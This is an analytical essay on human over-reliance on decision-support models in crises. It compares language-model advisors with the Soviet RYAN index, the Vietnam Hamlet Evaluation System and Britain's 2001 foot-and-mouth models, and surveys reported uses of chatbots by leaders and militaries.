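# How fluent general-purpose AI advisors differ from past crisis decision models

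## What counts as over-trusting a decision model?

Governments have consulted computational models in crises for decades. The Soviet RYAN system of the 1980s used reports of Western activity to estimate how near a nuclear attack might be, and epidemic simulations use early case counts to forecast infections. More recently, officials have begun to consult language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary language, about crises as different as blockades and bank runs. Both kinds of model are decision-support systems, meaning software that gives a human decision-maker information or recommendations but does not make the decision. Armed forces already use such systems in combat. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), US Central Command reportedly used one of them, the Maven Smart System, in the 2026 war against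 Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take.

A leader can trust either kind of aid too much, but it takes care to tell when this has happened. Following machine advice that turns out to be wrong is not always a misjudgement, and a leader who readily overrules machines may do worse than one who never does.

### What the two kinds of model do

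An "earlier model" here means any computational model built to answer one kind of crisis question. Its makers choose the inputs and write the rules or equations that turn them into a score, a probability or a curve. A simple epidemic model takes the number of people infected, the rate at which they infect others and the time they need to recover, calculates tomorrow's infections from today's, and repeats. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model from the criminal courts. Its inputs are a person's age, sex, race, current charge and criminal history. A regression equation fitted to Pennsylvania sentencing records uses them to predict whether police will arrest the person again within three years. The model makes only this prediction, and it was correct for 67% of the cases in the paper's analysis.

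Developers train a language model on examples rather than writing equations for war or contagion into it. They start with a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units with adjustable connections, and run billions or trillions of examples through it. In this stage, called pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the prediction is wrong. The next stage is fine-tuning. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from a newer method that rewards correct answers, which works for mathematics and code. Strategic advice can't be checked against known answers in this way, so training for it presumably relies more on human preference. When someone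 asks the finished model a question, it builds the reply fragment by fragment, each based on the question and the text so far. "Reasoning" models generate intermediate steps before the answer. In what follows, an AI advisor is a general-purpose language model that someone consults for strategic or policy advice.

### Over-trust and its opposite

Over-trust means relying on advice more than its reliability on the question at hand warrants. Researchers mostly call this "over-reliance", and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as a behaviour, distinct from the attitude of trust. A minister may act on a forecast they distrust because there is no other, or admire a forecast without using it. Trust and reliance tend to go together, however, when people cannot fully understand what a machine is doing, as in most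 crises. Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in automation* that people then rely on the machine according to how much they trust it, whether the difficulty comes from the machine's complexity or from unexpected events.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn and her co-authors divide its results into errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because no alert came. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative, and it can also be deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and her co-authors, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement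 instead.

Calibration is the match between an advisor's stated confidence and how often it is right. An advisor is well calibrated if, when it gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 are correct. This is a weaker standard than accuracy, since an advisor that answers "50%" to every coin toss is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict the result. Users' trust is also well calibrated when it rises and falls with the advisor's actual reliability.

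Experimenters usually measure over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that they reject. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from a language model. They chose the cars so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. With the plainest display, participants accepted wrong advice in 14% of all trials. Only a quarter of the trials contained wrong advice, so they accepted about 56% of it. They also rejected about 32% of the right advice.

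Agreement with the advice does not prove reliance on it, either. A general who already expected an attack, and whose model then predicts one, gives the same final answer as a general who changed his mind because of the model. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found no agreed way of handling this. Ten compared the final decision with the advice. Another ten recorded the person's own answer beforehand and looked at cases where the advice contradicted it. This isolates the influence of the advice but leaves out every case in which the two agreed from the start. Those cases are important to count when an advisor leans towards the user's existing view.

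Language models make the two numbers even harder to measure. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a reply may argue for both options, or get the facts right and the logic wrong, and a user may accept the argument but reject the recommendation. Influence also builds up over a conversation, so there is no single moment of acceptance to record. They propose looking at outcomes instead, so that over-reliance means relying on the model and failing to reach the desired result. This definition is awkward for crisis decisions, because outcomes depend on luck as well as judgement. A leader who acts on advice that is right nine times in ten will sometimes act on wrong advice, and the failure alone does not show that they trusted the model too much.

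### An advisor who is right nine times in ten

Measuring over-trust only by the share of wrong advice a user accepts can make the better decision-maker look worse. Suppose an advisor is right 90% of the time on some class of yes-or-no questions, and the user alone is right 60% of the time. A user who always follows the advice is right 90% of the time but accepts all of the wrong advice. A user who follows it at random 70% of the time, and otherwise judges independently, accepts less of the wrong advice but is right only 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81% of the time.

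Suppose the advisor is right on 90 of 100 questions, the user is right on 60, and their errors are independent. Then both are right on 54 questions and both are wrong on 4. The advisor alone is right on 36, and the user alone on 6. They therefore disagree on 42 questions, and the advisor is right on 86% of those. A user who can't tell which disagreements they are right about should defer to the advisor on all of them.

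Berger and colleagues turn this reasoning into a formula. Write h for the user's accuracy and m for the machine's. Let a be the share of right advice, and b the share of wrong advice, that the user adopts when the two disagree. Then

accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)(1 − b) + (1 − h)ma

The first term covers the questions that the user and the model both get right, the second those where the user correctly rejects the model's advice, and the third those where the user correctly accepts it. With the numbers above, the expression becomes 0.54 + 0.06(1 − b) + 0.36a, so accepting good advice has six times the weight of rejecting bad advice.

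Real people seem to get this backwards. Across ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions about subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and news headlines, people who disagreed with a correct AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When they disagreed with an incorrect one, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. At these rates, the user in the 90/60 example would get only 71% of the questions right, despite usually rejecting the AI's wrong answers.

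| What the user does when the advice conflicts with their own view | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Follows it at random, 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 81% |
| Follows it at the rates Berger and colleagues found | 20% | 66% | 71% |
| Never follows it | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Always knows which of the two is right | 0% | 0% | 96% |

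A user can outperform the advisor only by telling good advice from bad, which takes considerable skill. To be right more than 90% of the time, the user must reject wrong advice at more than six times the rate at which they reject right advice.

The used-car experiment is a real counterpart. Participants would have made 75% of decisions correctly if they had always followed the advice, but they made only 62% to 67% correctly, depending on the display. They overrode the advice in about 30% of trials, and an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. Accuracy rose with fuller displays, which included explanations and separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications. Mishra and colleagues found that people who saw these displays accepted more of the right advice (77%, up from 68%) and apparently more of the wrong advice too (65%, up from 56%).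 They had become more compliant, which improves accuracy when the advisor is usually right.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the distinction into their definition. They compare a person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and uses it as well as possible. The person over-relies if they side with the AI, when they and the AI disagree, more often than the rational decision-maker would. The loss from siding with the AI too often is then separate from the loss from siding with it on the wrong occasions. Reanalysing an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions, they found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal but lost very little by doing so. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. By this standard, the user in the example who always gives way, and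 who has no way of spotting the advisor's mistakes, does not over-trust it.

Errors in a crisis rarely do equal harm, though the discussion so far has assumed they do. In the example, always following the advice produces 6 errors that the user alone would have avoided, and always ignoring it produces 36 that the advisor would have avoided. If accepting wrong advice does more than six times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the user does better to ignore the advisor altogether, even though the advisor is right 90% of the time and the user 60%. Six is not a large ratio when the wrong advice is to launch nuclear weapons on a false alarm. Guo and colleagues therefore measure mistakes of reliance by the losses they cause rather than by their number.

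*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a rational person may follow an AI less accurate than themselves because the expected gain from working the problem out is smaller than the effort. The effect shrinks as the stakes rise, so it should be weak in a decision about war. But a leader with ten minutes to decide may be unable to make that effort, however high the stakes.

Philosophers disagree about whether the judgement of a more accurate system should replace a person's own or count as one reason among others. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends the second view, partly because blind deference exposes people to hidden errors and biases. As the example shows, a user's other reasons improve the decision only if they provide some information about when the advisor fails. Unlike a general unease about machines, an ambassador's knowledge of a foreign leader might provide that information.

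### Why crises teach so little

These calculations all assume that someone knows the 90 and the 60, as someone does in an experiment. In the used-car study, three car experts set the right answers. In the military experiment by Kahn and colleagues, participants had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and they began with five practice rounds with immediate feedback on each. A head of government has neither a set of right answers nor practice rounds with immediate feedback.

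Crises are rare. If a leader faces three in a term of office, an advisor that is right only 60% of the time has about a 22% chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) of being right in all three. One that is right 90% of the time has a 27% chance of being wrong at least once. The leader can therefore learn little about which advisor they have from whether its record is perfect. Guo and colleagues face the same problem in statistical form: when every case presents a different set of signals, no one can directly estimate how often a given signal goes with a given outcome. They address this by grouping similar cases, which requires having enough similar cases to group.

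Feedback also comes late. The full toll of an epidemic or the real intentions of an adversary may become clear only after the decision-makers have left office, and by then they or their successors have had to make further decisions.

The hardest problem is that acting on a warning can destroy the evidence of whether it was right. Suppose an index points to an imminent attack, the government puts its forces on alert, and no attack comes. The alert may have deterred an attack, or nobody may have planned one. The same problem arises when an epidemic forecast leads to a lockdown, followed by far fewer deaths than predicted. An observer cannot tell from either outcome alone whether the leader accepted right or wrong advice, so neither case can be counted in the two reliance measures. People who believed in the model can say it prevented a disaster, while those who doubted it can call the warning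 a false alarm, and both can go into the next crisis more confident than before.

Users who cannot learn a model's reliability from its record have to judge it by how its output reads, how well it has done on unrelated questions, whether anyone can inspect its workings, whether it agrees with them, and who vouches for it. Earlier models and AI advisors differ in each of these respects. A comparison should assess whether each difference leads people to accept more wrong advice or helps them tell it from right advice, given the harm an error in a crisis can do.

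## How did leaders come to over-trust earlier models?

Three earlier models are useful to compare: a Soviet index of the danger of nuclear attack, an American system for grading Vietnamese villages, and British simulations of a livestock epidemic. People still disagree about all three, which matters because leaders did not over-trust a model if they ignored it or if its advice was good.

### RYAN and the fear of a surprise attack

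RYAN is an abbreviation of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, used the name for both a computer model that compared Soviet with American strength and a connected worldwide search for signs that NATO was preparing to strike. In *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board pieced together an account of both from intelligence reports. Its report stayed secret until 2015.

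The model's database held 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the state budget, the labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves.

The program set the total power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. Its experts thought a score of 60 would keep the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike, but they preferred 70 to leave a margin. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. If American power had grown by another 12.5% while Soviet power stayed the same, the score would have been exactly 40. A modest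 error in the weights could have had the same effect.

The score also measured strength, but the leaders needed to know about American intentions. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, even though it had not attacked while it held a nuclear monopoly, which lasted until 1949. The model's estimate of Soviet weakness may well have been correct. According to the Board, American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed to achieve its wartime aims.

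The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, is said to have received monthly reports from the model. The KGB had told the Politburo in the late 1970s that it could not assess the strategic balance without such a model.

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new US administration was preparing for war, and he made warning of an attack the service's top priority. In February 1983 headquarters ordered its stations in NATO countries to report on the subject every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. The officers in London who handled political reporting did not believe an attack was coming, but they sent alarming items to satisfy Moscow. When a local campaign for blood donors matched an item on the list of warning signs, London reported it, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. Hospitals ask for donors in peacetime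 too, so the campaign was almost no evidence of war. London also sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable. The Board described the result as a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which anxious leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more anxious.

Soviet forces also reacted in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The Board concluded that at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike launched under cover of the exercise, but it did not trace these preparations to the computer. It found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model's output, and it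 thought the model's influence on the Politburo was unclear. The Board called its whole account a "plausible interpretation" of a large but incomplete body of evidence.

Several historians reject that interpretation. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues from Soviet and East European documents that Soviet leaders never took Able Archer for a real attack, and that RYAN could not have convinced them it was one. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told Markus Wolf, his counterpart at the Stasi, the East German security service, that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken" on the project. Officials were still arguing over which warning signs to include, and did not settle the final list of 292 until 1986. Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, recorded that the KGB had set up a division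 for RYAN only in July 1984. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, likewise concludes from the Stasi files that the project began in 1979 as a trial of computers in intelligence analysis, and that the KGB did not start putting it into operation until 1984.

Miles also points out that much of the story depends on one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. The documents he smuggled out confirm that RYAN existed, but none of them connects it to Able Archer. Other historians who doubt that war was close include Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny.

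The argument continues. In *Apocalypse Averted*, Kaplan (2021) argued from newly released American documents that the two sides came closer to nuclear war than historians had known. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, holds that Soviet leaders' fear was real and that they also used it as propaganda. In *Able Archer*, Fraise and colleagues (2023) reviewed the debate and concluded that it needs further research.

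The Stasi files mostly concern the search for warning signs, so they are weaker evidence about the monthly strength score, which the Board described from sources that the US government still withholds. But if Miles is right, RYAN is a poor example of leaders over-trusting a model. People close to the project distrusted it. Wolf later called it a "burdensome waste of time", and a senior party official noted that American warning computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet missiles. RYAN is better evidence of a narrower fault, that people who supply a model's inputs learn which inputs their superiors want, though much of the detail about the London office presumably comes from Gordievsky.

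### The American estimates of 1984

The Board was just as critical of written analysis by US intelligence agencies. In May and August 1984, the agencies sent the president two Special National Intelligence Estimates, joint written judgements on an urgent question. The estimates contained no index or threshold. The analysts wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", and they dismissed Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda.

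The Board objected to how certain the estimates were. The analysts had little intelligence about what Soviet leaders intended, and they had defended a strong conclusion by explaining away the facts that did not fit. Both estimates had reportedly gone to outside readers and both mentioned alternative scenarios, but these usual safeguards had not helped, and in the Board's view each estimate still amounted to a single forecast. Neither included a warning to the president about what might happen if he rejected the correct explanation.

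The Board wanted analysts to set out each main interpretation in full, and in this case there were three. Soviet leaders might have been using propaganda to slow the American build-up and divide NATO. They might have been exaggerating the threat because of a power struggle or to excuse a failing economy. Or they might really have believed that the United States was seeking the power to strike first. Analysts would then give each interpretation a rough probability, such as "slightly better than even", and assess the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. They would also list future events that should change the reader's mind. The Board wanted analysts to stop forcing conclusions out of inadequate evidence, but it did not want bland documents that avoided any conclusion.

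A made-up example shows why the second weight matters. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that the Soviet fear is real, and that dismissing a real fear would do ten times as much harm as taking a false one seriously. Dismissing it has an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and taking it seriously has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The president should therefore act as if the fear may be real, for instance by toning down a military exercise, even though it probably isn't. An estimate that gave only the most likely explanation would lead him to dismiss the fear.

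During Able Archer, American commanders in Europe saw the unusual Soviet alert and did not raise their own alert level. The Board thought this was the right response but attributed it to instinct, because nobody had told the officers what the Soviet alert might mean.

Historians who doubt the war scare would say that the 1984 analysts were largely right. The Board's criticism still holds, because a forecaster who claims certainty on thin evidence is badly calibrated even when the forecast comes true. The Board also admitted that part of its own confidence came from information that nobody had in 1984. Human analysts writing prose could mislead a president about how much they knew, just as a score could.

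### Grading the hamlets of South Vietnam

In 1967 the US Department of Defense began using the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure how secure South Vietnam's villages were from Communist forces. A *Glossary* of the system's terms shows that District Senior Advisors, Americans attached to each district, filled in the questionnaires. According to workshop notes published by the arts organisation Constant, they answered 18 questions about each hamlet every month, and IBM machines processed the answers. Half the questions dealt with security and half with development, such as schools and health care. The advisors answered each question with a grade from A, the best, to E.

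The early version of the program averaged the grades. A hamlet with nine As for development and nine Es for security would get a C, which officials counted as "relatively secure". Later versions were more elaborate. *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)*, an online collection of the system's manuals, lists a program called "Bayesian Score". A Bayesian calculation starts with a probability for each grade and revises it after each answer. Suppose a hamlet is equally likely to deserve an A or a C, and government officials sleep overnight in 90% of A hamlets but only 30% of C hamlets. If officials do sleep there, the probability of an A rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. The arithmetic is sound, but the 90% and the 30% are somebody's guesses, and the final grade doesn't show how good those guesses were.

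The results went to American headquarters in Saigon and to Washington. According to the defence research organisation CNA, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara based his assessment of the war on the system, counts of enemy dead and a series of analytical reports. In late 1967 officials cited the system's estimate that about two-thirds of the population lived in relatively secure places as proof of progress. At the end of January 1968 Communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive, and the share of people living in such places fell to about 60%.

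Tet was an imperfect test of the system because the attackers concentrated on towns, while the questionnaires covered hamlets. Many of the hamlet grades may therefore have been accurate. Officials had treated a measure of village security as a measure of how the whole war was going.

There were also reasons to doubt the hamlet reports. *The Day Loc Tien Was Pacified* (Ellsberg, 1968) describes a ceremony at which officials declared three hamlets secure after government teams had worked there for about ten weeks. The American district advisers doubted that anything fundamental had changed, but the Vietnamese district chief was satisfied that the hamlets met the six official criteria. The local authorities wanted to finish their 1966 programme and start on the hamlets for 1967. Ellsberg found that even in fairly safe areas the teams had persuaded few villagers to commit themselves to the government.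 The ceremony was separate from the computer grades, but the grades depended on similar local judgements. An adviser could hardly inspect all 183 hamlets in the district every month, so he had to rely heavily on reports from officials who had targets to meet.

CNA judges that McNamara's methods left out qualitative judgement and ignored how much conditions varied from place to place. *Embracing the Fog of War* (Connable 2012), a RAND Corporation study of assessment in Vietnam and Afghanistan, faults the whole approach of collecting numbers from a varied conflict and adding them up at headquarters. It proposes what it calls contextual assessment instead. On this view, better questionnaires would not have solved the problem. Others have found more value in the data, and social scientists still use the surviving files to study the war. Leaders had trusted the assessment process too much, but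 CNA reports that by the end of the war they had dismissed all of it as invalid.

### The foot-and-mouth models of 2001

Foot-and-mouth disease is a highly infectious viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs. When it broke out in Britain in February 2001, the agriculture ministry was still suffering from criticism of how it had handled mad cow disease. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Modeling disease spread* (2009), the ministry was not ready for an outbreak on this scale. The established response was to kill the animals on infected farms, trace and kill those that had been in dangerous contact with them, and stop the movement of livestock. The government also brought together an ad hoc group of mathematical modellers.

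The modellers used the location of each farm, the number of animals of each species on it and the dates of the cases so far. In one of the main models, the chance that healthy farm i caught the disease on a given day was

1 − exp(−Sᵢ × Σⱼ Tⱼ K(dᵢⱼ))

Here Sᵢ is the farm's susceptibility, which rises with the number of its animals. Tⱼ is the infectiousness of each infected farm j, and K(dᵢⱼ) is a number that shrinks as the distance between the two farms grows. The program adds up the threat from every infected farm, turns the total into a probability and draws a random number to decide whether the farm catches the disease. It repeats this for every farm and every day. The modellers could run the simulation many times under each policy and compare the results. Because K is largest at short distances, farms next to an infected one tend to be in most danger, and some of them will have the disease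 before any animal looks ill.

Modellers advised ministers while the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic was still growing. The University of Warwick's *Impact*, which gives the modellers' side, describes this as probably the first use of real-time modelling to guide policy. Private Eye's *Not the Foot and Mouth* (2001), a hostile account in a satirical magazine, has a section headed "The Computer Takes Over", which places the start of model-guided policy in the last ten days of March.

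The government then adopted the contiguous cull, the automatic slaughter of all susceptible animals on farms bordering an infected one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists links this policy to the deaths of nearly six million animals, but the models' influence on policy cannot explain all of those deaths. About two million animals died because movement restrictions had stranded them or farmers could no longer sell them. The other four million include animals on infected farms, which the traditional policy would have killed anyway.

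Veterinary scientists attacked both the models and the policy. *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) described the culling policy as "driven by unvalidated predictive models". According to the abstract of a lecture at Hokkaido University, the modellers relied on data from dissimilar epidemics, used inaccurate figures for the animals on farms and made improbable biological assumptions. These faults would affect K, S and T directly. A code review like the one a Covid-19 model later received would not have caught them, because a program can run correctly on bad data.

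In the most damaging critique, *Destructive tension* (2011), Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues calculated that the traditional slaughter policy and a national ban on moving livestock had brought the spread under control seven days before the contiguous cull began. If so, killing healthy animals in the cull was not necessary to bring the disease under control.

The modellers at the University of Warwick accept that culling neighbouring farms risks killing uninfected animals. But they argue that their model reproduces the main features of the epidemic, and that killing only the livestock on infected farms would have led to a much larger and longer outbreak. This does not quite answer the critics, because the traditional policy also covered dangerous contacts. The modellers would need to compare that policy with and without the contiguous cull. Their argument also relies on the kind of simulation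 that the critics distrust.

Both sides could be partly right, because the damage a shrinking epidemic does depends on how fast it shrinks. Suppose 100 farms are infected and each passes the disease to an average of 0.9 others. The epidemic will still reach another 100 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 900 farms before it dies out. If extra culling lowers the average to 0.6, it will reach only another 150. The cull could therefore have helped even if the epidemic was already shrinking when it began. Measuring its effect would require knowing how fast the epidemic would have declined without it, which nobody could observe.

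### Causes the cases share

The models' output matched what their users already feared or hoped. The highest Soviet commanders of the 1980s had come of age during the Second World War and had seen what followed Germany's surprise attack in 1941. Miles notes that guarding against another such attack was at the core of their military doctrine. In Vietnam, Washington wanted evidence that the war was going well, and the grades seemed to provide it. A ministry that had mishandled one animal disease had good reason to want a decisive policy for the next. Advice that matches a fear or hope is not necessarily wrong, because some fears are justified, but people are less likely to ask how its figures were produced.

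Apparent precision made the models harder to question. Almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the Board suspected that this made them especially likely to trust a seemingly scientific measure of the strategic balance. A score of 45 against a threshold of 40 looks like an instrument reading, but it depends on thousands of weights that specialists chose by judgement. In Vietnam, advisers' impressions were converted into letter grades and then into a national percentage that showed none of their doubts. The 1984 estimates show that confident wording can hide uncertainty just as well as numbers can.

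Superiors' expectations distorted the inputs in two of the cases. KGB headquarters praised alarming reports and sent reminders when its London station missed a deadline, and Vietnamese officials had annual quotas of hamlets to secure. The foot-and-mouth models had poor inputs simply because the livestock records were inaccurate. Better records would have improved the British models, but a larger database would not have helped RYAN as long as officers were filling it to please Moscow.

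Critics existed, but outside challenge was weak in all three cases. Two KGB officers in London complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, but the office went on reporting. The foreign minister instructed Soviet ambassadors not to obstruct the intelligence officers' work. The Army Concept Team in Vietnam's *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968) reached army headquarters that May, three months after Tet. The British vets had the expertise to dispute the models, but the epidemic left little time to argue. Critiques by Kitching and colleagues and by Mansley and colleagues appeared five and ten years after the cull, respectively.

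## Who asks language models for strategic advice, and how do they differ from earlier models?

Only specialists could run RYAN or the foot-and-mouth simulations, but a prime minister can question a language model from a phone. By late 2026, several leaders and ministers had said publicly that they use language models. They mostly describe checking facts, learning about unfamiliar subjects or improving drafts, and few of these uses amount to asking what to do. The best-known account of a leader asking a language model about a military operation comes from an unnamed official, not the leader.

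### Leaders and ministers

In August 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often uses ChatGPT and similar tools for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) reports that he asks what others have done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. This is policy advice, though a leader who asks for the opposite view is at least looking for criticism.

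While he was Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT for policy advice and suggestions of podcasts to appear on, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). He also asked it to define terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion", according to a New Scientist article that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, have kept chatbots out of their ministerial work. Other use in government is for drafting. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026) reports that an aide asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech by Prime Minister Andy Burnham. The government said that nobody used the suggestions.

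South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's Gemini in a dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend cabinet meetings. His office said he had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions. Na Kyung-won, an opposition politician, then put her own question to Gemini and received a warning that using the president's supervisory authority to justify attendance could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. She accused Lee of wording his question to get a favourable answer (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). Both politicians could cite Gemini for their own side, though the two answers may not conflict, since a practice can be lawful and still threaten neutrality.

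Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he uses AI but refused to say how. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a TIME magazine report that he spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, with Musk in the Oval Office. Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok's reply was that Maduro was deeply unpopular and many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the next month, and people celebrated in the streets.

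House Judiciary Democrats (2026) object in a letter that Trump consulted Grok but not Congress, and they demand that he preserve the exchanges. Their letter is partisan and relies on press reports. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that there is no evidence that the chatbot determined the operation. Trump was already ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats, and the reported question was a request for a prediction, not a recommendation.

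Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious. One correct prediction, especially an easy one, is weak evidence for that. Suppose an excellent advisor gets questions like this right 95% of the time and a mediocre one 85%. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should, after one right answer, raise the probability that the advisor is excellent from 50% to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. Grok's other answers that day may have given Trump better grounds for his opinion.

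### Armed forces

The US Department of Defense supplies language models to its staff as a matter of policy. A strategy it released in January 2026 requires it to adopt the most capable new models within 30 days of their release. In May it raised the number of companies whose models may run on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets. They argue that no Pentagon office can independently test such models on the scale required. These facts establish that officers have access to language models and use them for targeting, but they are much weaker evidence that commanders ask the models for strategic advice.

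A leader can also depend on a language model without consulting one. House Judiciary Democrats cite a CNN story about an intelligence report alleging that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo.

However, not every error in a force that uses AI comes from the AI. The same letter cites a press report that attributes an American strike on an Iranian school partly to over-reliance on AI. Kane and Chaudhry, themselves critics of hasty adoption, think the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases.

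Planning staffs have tried language models mainly in exercises. At the US Army War College in July 2025, one team used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, but one still replied, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) say in *AI Command and Staff* that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

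In another exercise that month, about a Chinese cyber-attack, students chose a far less aggressive policy than the model first recommended. Neither the students nor the model mentioned Taiwan, which the facilitator considered an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models cannot reason about situations without precedent, though they call their evidence anecdotal. One exercise with a model from 2024 can't establish a limit on language models in general, and the students made the same omission as the model.

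### Planning exercises at the Marine Corps staff college

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College ran five planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year, and in four of them a few student officers had access to a language model. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws on surveys of the students and the vendor's usage records. The officers were most likely to use the model early, during mission analysis, when a team gathers ideas about the problem before narrowing them down. They used it less in the later steps, when the team develops and compares courses of action. Those who kept using it reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu suggest that persistence led to the better answers, but officers who were already getting good answers also had more reason to persist.

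Students turned to the model more often outside their own expertise. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener to use it when the exercise gave him the role of a logistics or information planner. In the final and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialities, so they felt little need to ask the model, and those who did often found its answers redundant. Many students had also started out enthusiastic but became frustrated when they could not get useful results, and students in small groups tended to settle questions by talking to one another.

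An officer outside his field has the most to gain from advice, because his own accuracy there is low. He should usually defer to an advisor that knows more, by the reasoning of the 90/60 example. But he is least able to tell which of its answers are wrong. Heads of government are in this position on most questions in a crisis.

The college did not score the plans against a right answer, so its exercises can't show whether anyone over-trusted the model. Chapa and Cantu worried more that officers would neglect it. They recommend fixed points in the planning process at which teams must compare their own analysis with the model's.

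### What practitioners expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between April and July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. Most use AI tools at least several times a week, but that figure covers all uses, not only advice.

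Respondents thought AI's greatest military benefits would be in cyber defence (73%) and intelligence analysis (61%), followed by decision support. Their most common worry, which 62% placed among their top three military risks, was that AI would speed up operations beyond what human commanders can control. In written answers, many called current models error-prone and wanted human experts to check them, and some warned about automation bias. Others thought officials underestimate AI, and one respondent said the same community both trusts AI too much and underestimates it.

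Only 10% of respondents said developers should prioritise general-purpose AI systems with high autonomy. General-purpose systems with low autonomy and narrow systems with high autonomy tied for first place at 28% each. An AI advisor is a general-purpose system that leaves the decision to a person, so the respondents' caution was not aimed at advisors as such. 96% also said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, although a president who always followed the model's recommendation would technically comply with that rule.

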